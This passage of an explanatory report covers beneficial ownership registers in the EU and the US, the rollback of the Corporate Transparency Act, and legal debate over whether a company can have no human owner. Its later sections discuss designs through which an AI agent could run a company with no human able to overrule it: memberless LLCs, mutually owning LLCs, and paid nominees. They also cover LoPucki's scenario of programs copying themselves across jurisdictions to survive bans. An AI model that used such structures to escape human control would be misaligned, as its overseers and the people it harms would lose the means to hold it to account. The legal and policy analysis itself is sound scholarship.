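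Kyckr's *Beneficial Ownership Registers in the EU* reports that 23 of the 27 member states have made legitimate-interest access lawful, but that only 12 have registers open in practice to everyone the directive covers, including journalists and researchers from outside the EU. Kyckr has a commercial interest in the subject, so an independent count would be better evidence, but the gap between law and practice fits Germany's earlier experience. Since 10 November 2026, registers have had to answer requests within 12 working days.

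The legal basis for this system now looks secure. Several Italian trust companies challenged it after Italy told them to disclose whose property they managed under a *mandato fiduciario*, a contract in which a firm manages assets that the client still owns. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced on 21 May, in *Anti-money laundering* (2026), that legitimate-interest access is compatible with the rights to privacy and data protection. According to eucrim's legal news report *ECJ*, the Court distinguished this form of access from the one in the Luxembourg case because the number of people who can see the information is no longer potentially unlimited.

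The Court also held that Italy could treat these contracts like trusts and apply the disclosure rules to them. This matters for nominees because the contracts put a professional firm between an owner and the outside world, much as nominee arrangements do. A country can require disclosure of such an arrangement even if ownership of the property never changes hands.

### The EU's rules from 2027

Article 66 of the EU regulation that applies from July 2027 requires nominee directors and shareholders to tell the company whom they act for, and the company must pass this on to the central register. If Larch Row were an EU company, Tom would have to name Ana. The rule has the same weakness as FATF's, since a nominee willing to lie can leave the form blank, but a formation agent with hundreds of nominee appointments would find the omission harder to explain.

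Foreign companies will also have to report their beneficial owners if they start a business relationship with an EU bank, buy property in the EU or win a public contract there. The same will apply if they buy a car costing €250,000 or more, or a boat or aircraft costing €7.5 million or more. Germany and Latvia already require foreign companies to register before becoming a bank's customer, according to Transparency International EU. Without such a requirement, a company from a place with no register could open an EU bank account without appearing on one.

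The European Commission must also assess by July 2029 whether some riskier kinds of company need a threshold below 25%. If the threshold for Larch Row were 20%, Ana would have to appear on the register for her stake through Fern, and so would the three investors if they really owned their shares. If they were her nominees, they would have to lie to avoid trouble, but investigators would at least have three more people to question.

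## What is left of the US Corporate Transparency Act?

The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 is still law, but fewer than one in a thousand of the companies that originally had to report under it still do. The Act created a federal ownership register, and companies began reporting to it in January 2024. The Treasury Department has since exempted every company formed in the United States. Twenty states and the District of Columbia are suing to make the Treasury apply the Act again.

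### The gap in state registration

Delaware does not ask who owns a new company, and other states generally don't either. An investigator who came across Heron Kiln's name on a suspicious invoice would have to start with its registered agent. A 2016 federal rule requires banks to identify the owners of a company that opens an account, but the investigator would first have to find out which bank the company uses.

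In its 2022 risk assessment, the Treasury called the lack of timely access to ownership information a key weakness in American defences against money laundering. *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) repeats that finding. It is the interim rule in which the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the ownership register, cut the register back.

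Congress passed the Act as part of a defence bill, which became law on 1 January 2021 after Congress overrode President Trump's veto. The Act's stated purposes, which the ethics watchdog CREW (2025) quoted in a comment to FinCEN, include supporting national security and law enforcement work against money laundering, and bringing the country into line with international standards.

### What companies had to report

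FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) covered corporations, LLCs and other entities created by filing a document with a state or tribal office, as well as foreign companies registered to do business in a state. Foreign companies not registered in any state never had to report.

Each company had to report to FinCEN everyone who owned or controlled at least 25% of it, and everyone who exercised substantial control over it. The report included each person's name, date of birth and address, and the number and an image of a passport or similar document. Companies formed from 2024 onwards also had to report their "company applicants", meaning the person who filed the formation papers and the person mainly responsible for directing the filing. If a formation agent's clerk had filed Heron Kiln's certificate in 2024, FinCEN would have received the clerk's details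 as well as Ana's and Ben's.

Under the Act, someone acting as another person's nominee or agent did not count as a beneficial owner, so if Larch Row had been a Delaware company, it would have had to report Ana instead of Tom. The control test also counted anyone who made a company's important decisions, which left very few companies with nobody to report. Larch Row could lawfully report no owner under the EU's definition, but not under the American one. It would have been hard to complete the form truthfully for a company run entirely by software.

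The Act exempted 23 kinds of entity, including banks, listed companies and many charities. Large operating companies were exempt if they had more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, an American office and over $5 million in annual sales. These organisations already disclose a good deal to regulators, or are hard to fake. But the exemptions left small firms with most of the paperwork, because a bakery with three employees fails the size test just as a shell company does.

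The public could never search the database. Federal agencies could use it for national security, intelligence and law enforcement, while state and local police needed a court's authorisation. Foreign governments had to ask through a federal agency, and banks needed the customer's consent. These limits avoided much of the privacy objection that closed Luxembourg's register to the public, but they also meant that no outsider could have used the database the way Woods used New Zealand's register to trace SP Trading's nominees.

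### From the first reports to the exemption

Companies that existed before 1 January 2024 had a year to file. Companies formed during 2024 had 90 days, and those formed later had 30. Business groups and others sued, arguing that the Act exceeded Congress's power over interstate commerce and that compulsory reports violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

A federal court in Alabama ruled against the Act in 2024, but its order protected only the parties to that case. On 3 December 2024, four weeks before the main deadline, a Texas court blocked enforcement nationwide in *Texas Top Cop Shop*. Another Texas judge suspended the reporting rule nationwide in *Smith* on 7 January 2025. The Supreme Court lifted the *Top Cop Shop* order on 23 January while the government appealed, but companies still did not have to file because the *Smith* order remained in force until 18 February,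 when the judge lifted it. FinCEN then gave most companies until 21 March to file.

On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens, US-formed companies or their owners. FinCEN made this policy a formal exemption in its interim rule, published on 26 March, and invited comments only afterwards. It said it could not have consulted the public before the 21 March deadline, which it had set itself a month earlier. It promised a final rule by the end of 2025 but did not announce one until 11 August 2026. The rule took effect on 14 August.

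In December 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit reversed the Alabama decision. It held that the Act on its face falls within Congress's power over commerce and does not violate the Fourth Amendment, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains. As of August 2026, the Supreme Court had not decided whether to hear the case.

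The appeal still matters even though the Treasury has stopped applying most of the Act. If the Act survives, a later administration could bring reporting back with another rule, without a vote in Congress. The Treasury calls the current exemption permanent, but that only means the rule has no expiry date.

### What the final rule does

FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026) makes the interim exemptions final and adds some new ones. Every company formed under state or tribal law is exempt, whoever owns it. Foreign companies that still report do not have to list US persons (broadly, citizens and residents) as owners or, under one of the new exemptions, as company applicants, and US persons do not have to give these companies their details.

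Only companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in a US state or tribal territory still have to report, and some of these qualify for one of the older exemptions. A newly registered company has 30 days from registration to file. It must give its name, US address, country of formation and tax number, and identify its foreign owners. A company with no premises or business address in the United States can give its registered agent's address. A company owned entirely by US persons must still file a report, but doesn't have to name its owners. Foreign companies that wilfully fail to report or give false information still face civil and criminal penalties (Weber and Issar, 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*).

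FinCEN originally expected about 32 to 33 million companies to report. It now expects about 28,000, according to Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. About 13,000 of those had filed by the end of 2025, and FinCEN expects roughly 1,800 new registrations a year. Foreign companies already registered when the interim rule appeared had to file by 25 April 2025, so if the estimates are right, around half of the companies still covered were months late at the end of the year.

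Some accounts give a lower total. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, puts the number of companies still covered by the interim rule at about 20,000. In the interim rule, FinCEN used that figure for companies that had not yet filed, so it does not count every company covered.

### Deleting the data already filed

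Millions of companies had obeyed the law before the Treasury changed it. FinCEN estimated that companies had incurred about 40% of the expected first-year costs by the end of 2024, which suggests that more than ten million had filed.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that FinCEN would delete information about any individual it reasonably believes to be a US person. A link to a US passport or driver's licence would be enough to support that belief. Relying on licences could also delete information about some foreigners, because states issue licences to people who are not US persons.

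Bisanz and colleagues, like Weber and Issar, report that FinCEN will delete information about US-formed companies too. If a foreigner truthfully reported owning a Delaware LLC in 2024, FinCEN could therefore delete the owner's information along with the company's. Such records may be among the most useful FinCEN holds, since the Treasury considers foreign ownership a heightened risk.

FinCEN plans to delete information about US persons from the database in a single operation, in coordination with the National Archives. It will post a public notice when it finishes but will not confirm each deletion, according to the law firm McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026). Information about US persons that FinCEN receives after 10 February 2027 will stay in the database.

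The deletion would be harder to reverse than the exemption. If a court or a later administration restored the duty to report, companies would have to file again, but their new reports would describe their owners at the time of filing. An investigator looking into a fraud from 2024 might need to know who owned the company in 2024.

### The Treasury's reasons

The Act allows the Treasury Secretary to exempt "any entity or class of entities", but only after finding that their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be "highly useful" to agencies fighting money laundering, terrorist financing, serious tax fraud and other crimes. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing, and both did.

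The public-interest finding rests mainly on cost. FinCEN had estimated that initial reports would cost companies $21.7 billion in the first year, or about $660 per company, and $3.3 billion in each later year, with billions more for updates. Its 2025 estimates of the cost per company range from $82 for one with a simple structure, whose report takes about 90 minutes, to $2,593 for one with a complex structure. Heron Kiln, with two owners who run it themselves, would be near the bottom of that range.

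In the interim rule, FinCEN estimates the saving at about $9 billion a year, which is probably too high. The figure is a five-year average that includes all the costs of the expensive first year, although companies had already spent about 40% of that year's total. Without the money already spent, FinCEN's numbers give an average saving of about $7.2 billion a year over the five years, and $5.6 billion in a typical later year. FinCEN also notes in a footnote that a company saves less if it has to gather the same information anyway to open a bank account. Even with these corrections, the cost to honest businesses is large.

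The evidence on how useful the ownership records are is much weaker. The Treasury argues that most small businesses are legitimate, which is true but doesn't show that a record of their owners has little value. Police keep records of all registered cars because they don't know in advance which one they will need to trace. FinCEN acknowledged in the interim rule that it had not done the analysis needed to estimate the value of the lost information, and that its earlier estimates of that value were partly speculative.

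The Treasury also argues that investigators have other sources, chiefly subpoenas and banks' records of who owns their customers. These are real alternatives when investigators have followed money into an American account. They help less when a company has no such account, or when investigators want to find every company connected to one person, which would mean searching thousands of banks' files instead of one database. FinCEN also wrote in 2022 that the bank rule does not collect ownership information when a company is created.

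FinCEN received 118 public comment letters, of which 40 supported the exemptions, 28 opposed them and 50 took no side, by Aschettino's count. Anyone could comment, so these counts are weak evidence of the exemptions' merits.

### The foreign owner of an American company

Critics object most strongly that a foreigner can avoid the register by forming a company in the United States. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a Washington national security think tank, pointed out in its comment on the interim rule that a "domestic" company can have entirely foreign owners. The rule supports this reading because it defines a reporting company by where it was formed, not by who owns it.

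Suppose an arms broker abroad wants a company that can sign leases in Delaware. If he registers his existing foreign company there, it must report him to FinCEN. If he forms a new Delaware LLC instead, neither he nor the LLC has to report anything. The table compares the reporting requirements for companies with no other exemption.

| Company and owner | Did the 2022 rule require the owner's details? | Does the 2026 rule require them? |
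|---|---|---|
| Delaware LLC with an American owner | Yes | No |
| Delaware LLC with a foreign owner | Yes | No |
| Foreign company registered in a state, with a foreign owner | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign company registered in a state, with an American owner | Yes | No |
| Foreign company not registered in any state | No | No |

The exemption for US persons creates another way to hide a company's owner. A foreign company could illegally treat an American nominee as its real owner and file a report that names no owner. Under the original rule, it would at least have had to give the nominee's name, which investigators could have followed up.

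Weber and Issar report that commenters on the rule raised the problem with FinCEN, which left the text unchanged and relied on banks' checks and existing investigative tools.

The Treasury's own reasons for keeping foreign companies on the register make this omission hard to defend. The interim rule cites two of the Act's original exemptions, for certain inactive companies and for companies that assist charities. A company with any foreign owner cannot use either one, which FinCEN reads as proof that Congress saw a heightened risk in foreign ownership. But these exemptions depend on who owns a company, so they exclude a foreign-owned Delaware company as well as one formed abroad. The Treasury could have exempted only US-formed companies with exclusively American owners, which would have relieved most small businesses while keeping the arms broker on the register, at least if he reported honestly.

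Such a compromise would require every US-formed company to work out whether it had a foreign owner, and a criminal could falsely claim that their company had none. But prosecutors could then charge the criminal with lying to FinCEN, whereas the present rule does not require US-formed companies to make any claim.

### The states' lawsuit

On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon. They want the court to strike down the interim and final rules and to stop the deletion while the case continues, according to the law firm Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) describes the Act as a law that helps police and prosecutors catch money launderers.

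The states mainly argue that FinCEN has rewritten the Act by exempting nearly everyone Congress wanted to cover. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) puts the exempt share at 99.9% of businesses, which matches FinCEN's estimates. Transparency International U.S.'s *TI US Comment on CTA IFR* (2025) made a similar argument about the interim rule, stressing that the Act expressly requires domestic companies to report.

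The Treasury's best answer is that the Act also expressly lets the Secretary exempt any class of entities, without limiting the size of the class. The states can reply that Congress would hardly have written 23 detailed exemptions if it had meant to let the Secretary exempt everyone else. They may have more success challenging the finding that the reports would not be "highly useful", because FinCEN offered so little evidence for it.

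The states might win only in part, because FinCEN relied on a different, older law to exempt US persons who own foreign companies. That law allows "appropriate exemptions" without requiring the same findings, so a court could reject the exemption for US-formed companies and leave the one for US owners of foreign companies in place.

The states also argue that the deletion would break federal record-keeping rules, and that FinCEN announced it without giving the public a chance to comment. This part of the case is the most urgent. In mid-November the final rule was still in force, and it was unclear whether FinCEN had started the deletion.

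### State registers and property purchases

States could collect ownership information themselves, since they register the companies. New York's LLC Transparency Act took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke says the federal exemption does not override it. But the act applies only to LLCs formed abroad and registered to do business in New York, so it largely duplicates what remains of the federal register. A foreigner who forms an LLC in New York or Delaware can avoid reporting to either.

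A handful of states still have ownership reporting requirements (Jean-Newman, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Ends BOI Reporting for U.S. Companies*). State rules are a poor substitute for a federal register, because a founder can register a company in any state. If one state started collecting owners' names, people who wanted secrecy could register in another and the first state would lose their fees, which gives Delaware a reason not to collect names.

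FinCEN had also tried to collect ownership information when a company or trust bought residential property without a mortgage, under a rule described in the law firm Roetzel & Andress' *FinCEN Finalizes Nationwide Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule Effective March 1, 2026*. These purchases matter because no lender checks the buyer. The professionals who handled the sale had to file the report, so a buyer could not avoid it simply by failing to file.

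The rule applied to sales completed from 1 March 2026, but a court struck it down on 19 March. The government appealed, and in late August the accounting firm BDO reported that the appeal was still pending and that nobody had to file. If the government wins, FinCEN could again learn who is behind a Delaware LLC that buys a house with cash. The rule would not cover an LLC that rents an office, signs contracts or holds other kinds of property.

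Congress could close the gap by amending the Act, for instance by removing the Secretary's power to exempt US-formed companies. Aschettino expects that opponents of the final rule may try to restore wider reporting.

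## Can a company exist with no human owner?

Lawmakers designed ownership registers on the assumption that every company has a human behind it, however well hidden. Yet some organisations lawfully have no owners. A nonprofit corporation in California can have no members, as LoPucki explains in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). Its directors then choose their own successors, but humans still run it. An ownerless AI agent would need a company with no human owner, in which no human had the right to overrule the agent.

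Shawn Bayern, a law professor in Florida, has argued since 2014 that American LLC statutes already allow a company to exist with no human owner. Critics say he misreads the statutes. None of the court decisions that Bayern and LoPucki cite involves a memberless LLC run by a program, so both sides are predicting how judges would read laws that legislators mostly wrote for other purposes.

### The LLC with no members

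Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, started from Bitcoin, a digital currency that anyone with the right cryptographic key can spend without a bank or an account in a person's name. A program can hold a key, so it could sell file storage, collect the payments and pay for the computers it runs on. It could also operate vending machines by paying people to install and fill them. But it could not own the machines or sign a supply contract, so Bayern looked to the LLC as a way to do both.

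In 1986 the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that bought back all its own shares and so became "ownerless". Bayern later showed how software might replace the people who would normally run such a company.

Suppose that Ana, the potter, writes a program that sells glaze recipes online, and wants it to carry on without her. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

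1. Ana forms an LLC, which we can call Glaze Archive, and becomes its only member.
2. She has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the program decides.
3. She transfers the computer and her rights in the software to the company.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

Everybody accepts the first and third steps, which are that an LLC can have a single member and that it can own computers and software.

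The second step is fairly strong. Work by another law professor, Lauren Scholz, suggests that courts might find an agreement too vague to enforce if it simply defers to a program. Bayern answers that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the founder can add as much detail as needed. This answer is convincing for a program that swaps recipes for payments under fixed rules, but less so for a general-purpose AI agent, because nobody could describe in advance what the company had agreed to do.

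Critics attack the fourth step. Bayern relies on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model text that several states have adopted. Section 701(a)(3) dissolves an LLC after "90 consecutive days" without members. Such gaps can arise innocently. If a family keeps its assets in an LLC and the last parent dies, the company may have no members until the children decide whether to join.

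Section 110(c) of the same act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. Bayern concludes that Ana's agreement could remove the time limit, though he acknowledges that the omission may have been an oversight. The official comment on the act's 2013 revision makes an oversight less likely, because it describes the grounds for dissolution, other than dissolution by a court or the state, as default rules that members can change.

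New York has a similar rule. Section 701(a)(4) of its statute, as quoted in Bayern, Burri and colleagues' *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, allows an LLC to stay memberless for 180 days or for any "other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". This wording supports Bayern's argument because it expressly lets the agreement change the limit, but a judge could fairly say that a "period" has to end.

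The design needs only one state to allow it. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal governance, so a company that was valid in its home state could do business in others. But Delaware has its own LLC statute, so an argument based on the uniform act does not automatically apply there.

Even if every step worked, Glaze Archive would still have to obey the law. It would owe fees and taxes, customers could sue it, and the state could dissolve it. If nobody answered a lawsuit, the customer would win by default. Bayern suggests the founder could hire a lawyer in advance to defend the company.

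### Scherer's objections and Bayern's reply

Matthew Scherer challenged the fourth step in a series of blog posts in 2017 and then in an article in the *Nevada Law Journal*. Bayern wrote his 2019 essay in reply and quotes Scherer's main claim that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". New York's statute, for instance, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Scherer also points out that the statutes put members or managers in charge of an LLC, and that New York's refers to a manager as "him or her".

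Bayern's argument about definitions is stronger. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute says how long an LLC may last without members. The pronouns are weak evidence, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. The uniform act distinguishes member-managed from manager-managed LLCs, but it defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed. An LLC with no members and no managers would therefore count as member-managed.

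Some of Bayern's best evidence comes from shelf companies. The drafters of the 2006 uniform act deliberately allowed an LLC to have no members when the state files its certificate, so that formation agents could create companies before finding buyers. Virginia allows this too, and its statute sets no default limit on how long the company can wait for its first member. In Minnesota, the 90-day limit on having no members applies only after the first member has joined. Legislatures have therefore accepted LLCs without members, at least while the companies are waiting to be sold.

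Bayern admits that a company waiting for a buyer is different from one that trades without ever having an owner, but he gives the difference too little weight. A rule that lets a company go without an owner for a time, either before its first owner or between owners, is weak evidence that the legislature wanted to let it do so forever. Scherer's broader objection, that judges would reject the result as absurd regardless of the statute's wording, is strongest here.

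Bayern replies by asking how the question would ever reach a judge. He imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC and sue. He asks whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money, or whether the state should auction it. Bayern doubts that the neighbours have any legal claim, and expects courts to avoid undoing honest sales merely because the buyer's structure was unusual.

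That is probably right about past sales, but a court would not have to undo them. As Bayern himself stresses, a dissolved LLC goes through a winding-up period, which can last years, and during that time it can still sue and sell its property. A judge could therefore leave the house sale alone, declare the LLC dissolved and have somebody close it down. This moderate remedy makes it easier for a court to side with Scherer.

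### Two companies that own each other

Bayern's second design avoids the question of whether an LLC can survive without members. The founder creates two LLCs, A and B, with operating agreements that both defer to the program. A becomes a member of B, and B becomes a member of A. The founder then leaves both, so each LLC's only remaining member is the other LLC, which is a legal person but not a human.

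LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA and a fierce critic of such companies, calls Bayern's reading of the law on memberless LLCs "questionable". But he thinks the pair of LLCs would probably work under nearly every American LLC statute, because the statutes let one company be a member of another. His conclusion carries some weight because he opposes the idea.

Having two companies own each other is still untested as a way to do without a human owner. Corporate law has long restricted circular ownership. Delaware does not let a subsidiary vote the shares it holds in its parent, because directors could otherwise use the company's money to keep themselves in office. Bayern notes that LLC statutes typically contain no such ban, and that neither company would need to vote anyway, since the operating agreements already put the program in charge. But if a judge thought the membership requirement existed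 to keep some human responsible, two companies that owned each other would fail it, just as a company with no members would.

LoPucki tested the Delaware rule that lets a corporation's founding certificate transfer the board's powers. He formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate provides that it has no board and that BA 230 LLC manages it. Delaware accepted the certificate and, later, an annual report that named no director. It still listed the corporation in good standing in August 2017. The state's acceptance is evidence of what the registry will file, but it is not a ruling that the arrangement is valid. LoPucki does not claim that a program ran the company.

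Bayern also describes ways to keep human members but make them powerless. An operating agreement could require the consent of 990 out of 1,000 scattered members before anyone could interfere with the program. More simply, four people who supported the project could stay on as members and agree to act only unanimously. Courts can dissolve a deadlocked LLC at a member's request, but they rarely do. These arrangements are on firmer legal ground than the memberless company, because supermajority rules are common. But they give investigators people to question, and any member might change their mind.

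His last argument is that nobody could stop such companies in practice, because operating agreements are private and a founder could name a false member. That may be true, but it does not help show that the company is lawful. A company with an invented member resembles the Hong Kong firm in the SP Trading case, whose listed director apparently did not exist.

### Why LoPucki expects crime to come first

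LoPucki accepts much of Bayern's legal analysis, and on that basis predicts that companies controlled by a program, with no human taking part in their decisions, will prosper "first and most" in crime and terrorism. He calls such a company an "algorithmic entity".

He argues that a program that locks people's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin could collect the money without a company, but would need one to spend much of it in the ordinary economy, for example to lease a building or sue a supplier. A false human identity would be a fragile substitute because it depends on fraud and may require the same person to appear repeatedly, whereas a company can send different employees to different meetings without surprising anyone.

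Bayern saw little danger in this, because a program can already do nearly all of it with the help of one willing human. LoPucki replies that the human is a safeguard. Most people, even criminals, would stop at some point, and the police can threaten them with prison. A program may have no sympathy for its victims and no fear of punishment. It can also copy itself into a new company within hours, whereas a human criminal has to recruit an accomplice or control both companies personally.

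To illustrate how copying could help a program survive, LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban such companies. On average, he writes, a program with a copy in each would survive in one. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that all ten passed a ban would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, and the chance that at least one copy survived would be about 65%. But many governments follow the same FATF standards, so one ban would make others more likely.

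He also lists reasons why people might launch such a company and then give up control of it. A founder might want to finance terrorism, harass an opponent, satisfy curiosity, or set up a charity that follows its donor's instructions more faithfully than human managers often do. Some might hope to avoid blame. If a founder told a program only to make money and it later arranged a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended it. The founder might still face a civil claim, because releasing a dangerous program may well be negligent and, as Bayern points out, limited liability does not protect members from claims over their own negligence.

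The evidence for LoPucki's prediction is mostly indirect. He shows that human criminals make heavy use of anonymous companies, and that the law would let a program use the same companies, but he reports no case in which a program controlled one. His claim that such a company would be impossible to punish also goes too far. The company would depend on employees, suppliers and property. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize anything within its borders, and the people who acted for the company could still go to prison.

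### Why states might not stop it

LoPucki's second claim is that governments could not prevent these companies because governments compete to sell registrations. A business can register in one place and operate almost anywhere else, still under the company law of the place where it registered. A state that banned companies run by programs would lose fees to a state that didn't. Delaware earned 27% of its budget from company fees and taxes in 2004 and now depends on them even more.

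To see how widely the problem extends, LoPucki examined eight other jurisdictions: Britain, Germany, Switzerland, the Cayman Islands, a free-trade zone in the United Arab Emirates, China, Japan and India. He chose them for variety, so they are not a representative sample. None allowed a company to start without members or shareholders, but all let other companies fill those roles. All but China and Japan let companies move in or out by selling their assets, merging or converting.

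Five of the eight required a company to have human representatives. LoPucki thinks this requirement would achieve little outside Switzerland and China, because a controlling shareholder can usually dismiss a representative who disobeys. Nominee directors already work under the threat of dismissal, and one who receives instructions by email may not know who or what is sending them.

The field experiments, which LoPucki also cites, support his view that a stranger can find a formation agent who will ask few questions. In an earlier study by Jason Sharman, 17 of the 45 agents who gave valid replies would form a company for a customer who supplied only a credit card and a delivery address. But somebody has to hold the card, and the customers in these studies were humans posing as other people. The studies found that checks are weak, but they did not test whether software could pass them.

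LoPucki's political forecast was partly wrong. In 2018 he wrote that a law making American companies disclose their owners was not a viable reform, and cited an estimate that an earlier bill had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act less than three years later, and the EU has kept tightening its own rules. But the Treasury has since exempted every company formed in the United States, which is close to the outcome he expected. Reform is therefore possible, though competition for fees makes it difficult.

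### English, German and Swiss law

Bayern joined European company lawyers to ask whether his designs would work outside the United States. The table combines their findings with LoPucki's.

| Legal form | Who must own it? | Which humans must run it? |
|---|---|---|
| UK company | At least one member, which can be a company but not the company's own subsidiary | At least one director |
| UK limited liability partnership | At least two members, both of which can be companies | None |
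| German GmbH (limited company) | At least one member when it is formed | At least one director |
| Swiss GmbH | At least one member, and it cannot own all of itself, even through a subsidiary | At least one manager |
| Swiss foundation | Nobody | A board of trustees, normally of three or more |

The most promising English form is the limited liability partnership, a cross between a partnership and a company. Its members can be companies, it needs no board, and its membership agreement is private. Bayern and colleagues think two corporate members could agree that a program's output will determine what the partnership does. The members would still have duties, such as approving the accounts, and somebody would presumably own those companies.

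In a bolder version, both members withdraw at the same moment. The law makes a member personally liable for letting the partnership trade for more than six months with fewer than two members, but here no member would remain. The statute also does not dissolve the partnership automatically. The article acknowledges that the arrangement would be unstable. A creditor could ask a court to wind up the partnership, and the registrar could eventually strike it off because nobody would be there to approve its accounts. The article, written in 2017, reports no known litigation on either version.

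Supporters of ownerless companies take some encouragement from *Salomon v Salomon*, an 1897 case in which English judges accepted a company that one man effectively owned, although many people thought Parliament had never intended to allow this. The case shows that courts can be practical about new structures. But Salomon was a person running a real business, so the judges did not have to accept a company with no human behind it.

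German scholars have argued about the company with no members, or *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, since 1915. A GmbH can lose its last member by acquiring all its own shares, or by inheriting them when that member dies. Max Hachenburg, who started the debate, thought such a company could continue indefinitely. The prevailing view today is that it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves.

A major objection is that a company with no members has nobody to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that a program could make them, but directors must still be natural persons. They also state that a GmbH's single member must be human, while LoPucki found that it can be another company. LoPucki's reading seems better, since the provision the article quotes refers only to "one person or several persons". If so, two GmbHs might be able to own each other, but each would still need a human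 director, and a public register would show its ownership.

Swiss law prevents circular ownership and requires human managers. A manager could let a program make the decisions, but a court might then hold the manager liable for them. A Swiss foundation has no members, so it needs no human owner, but it must have human trustees, a lawful purpose that benefits somebody, and permanent supervision by a public authority. A foundation could probably run a program that preserves old websites for the public, but one that existed only for the program's sake might fail because it had no beneficiaries.

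### Laws for blockchain-run organisations

Some legislatures have written rules for organisations governed partly by software. A blockchain, such as Bitcoin's, is a record that many computers keep jointly, and programs stored on one can count votes and release money automatically. Vermont created a type of LLC that can be governed "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology" (statute quoted in Bayern). Wyoming followed in 2021 and the Marshall Islands in 2022 with laws that let such organisations register as LLCs.

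Bayern cites Vermont's law as a sign that legislators welcome structures that take discretion away from human managers. That is fair, but these laws offer only limited support for an ownerless company, because they usually deal with groups of people who pool money and vote through software. A statute that lets a program carry out the members' votes does not necessarily allow a company to have no members, which is a much larger change.

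### Who would own a shelf company sold to an AI?

Buying a ready-made company avoids the need for a founder, since the company already exists, but the purchase must still put the shares or membership interest in somebody's name. Software cannot own them because in law, as LoPucki puts it, algorithms "are not entities; they are property", and property cannot own other property.

Suppose that an AI agent writes to the formation agent that holds Larch Row, asks to buy the company and pays the price. If Ana is using the AI agent, she is probably the buyer, because American law treats a program as a tool of the person who uses it, according to a legal commentary that Bayern quotes. That could be true even if she had not expected her software to buy a company, although she might then dispute whether she had agreed to the purchase.

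If no human or organisation stands behind the AI agent, the seller has no buyer to transfer anything to. The formation agent might take the money, send the documents and leave its own affiliate on the share register. Something similar already happens with human customers. A US Justice Department official told the Senate in 2009 that criminals buy shelf companies and never officially transfer the ownership, so investigators trace the company to a formation agent that has no record of the buyer. The AI agent might hold the passwords to everything Larch Row used, but the affiliate would still be the legal owner and could lawfully replace the directors and take the company back.

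A human nominee could take the shares instead. When Tom's firm held Larch Row for Ana, she had a declaration of trust that she could enforce in court. A program could not enforce one because it cannot sue, and a court probably would not recognise it as a beneficiary. The nominee might then own the company outright, or a court might award it to whoever had supplied the money. LoPucki argues that a nominee who really controls the shares can shut the program out. An ownerless AI agent would therefore depend on its nominee even more than a criminal who uses one does.

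The remaining buyer is another company. If a human had already set up LLCs A and B to own each other, and the courts accepted the arrangement, A could buy Larch Row like any other corporate customer. The share register would name A, and A could dismiss a nominee director who ignored the program. But someone would have had to solve the ownership problem earlier, when A and B were formed. If A had an ordinary owner, that owner would indirectly own Larch Row too, and the AI agent would be working for them.

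A shelf LLC that has never had a member comes closest to something a formation agent could supply directly to a program, because there would be no membership interest to transfer. In a state whose law allowed it, the formation agent could adopt an operating agreement that put the program in charge and then end its involvement. This is Bayern's first design with the formation agent in Ana's place, so it depends on the same disputed reading of the statutes. The formation agent would also be the person who had released the program, so anyone the program harmed would have an obvious defendant to sue for negligence.

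## Could an AI agent without an owner bank and contract through a bought company?

Even if a court accepted a company with no human owner, the company would need a tax number and a bank account to do much ordinary business, and it must name a human to get either. An AI agent can run a bought company for a real owner fairly easily, and could probably run one behind a paid stand-in for a while. Without any human to name, it could not complete the applications truthfully.

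### One shelf company with three kinds of owner

Suppose a formation agent sells a Delaware shelf company called Saltmarsh LLC. An AI program then uses the company to sell glaze recipes online, collect the payments and rent the servers the program runs on.

In the simplest version, Ana buys Saltmarsh and lets her program run it. She owns the company, and she can switch the program off.

In another version, nobody directs the program or is responsible for it. It pays Tom a monthly fee to be Saltmarsh's only member and manager on paper, and he follows the instructions it emails him. He may not know that the sender is software.

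Finally, suppose that Saltmarsh has no members or managers. Before withdrawing, the formation agent adopted an operating agreement under which the company acts as the program decides. This works only if courts accept an LLC with no members, which is doubtful.

| Check | Does it require a human? | Ana owns Saltmarsh | Tom stands in for a fee | Nobody owns or manages it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
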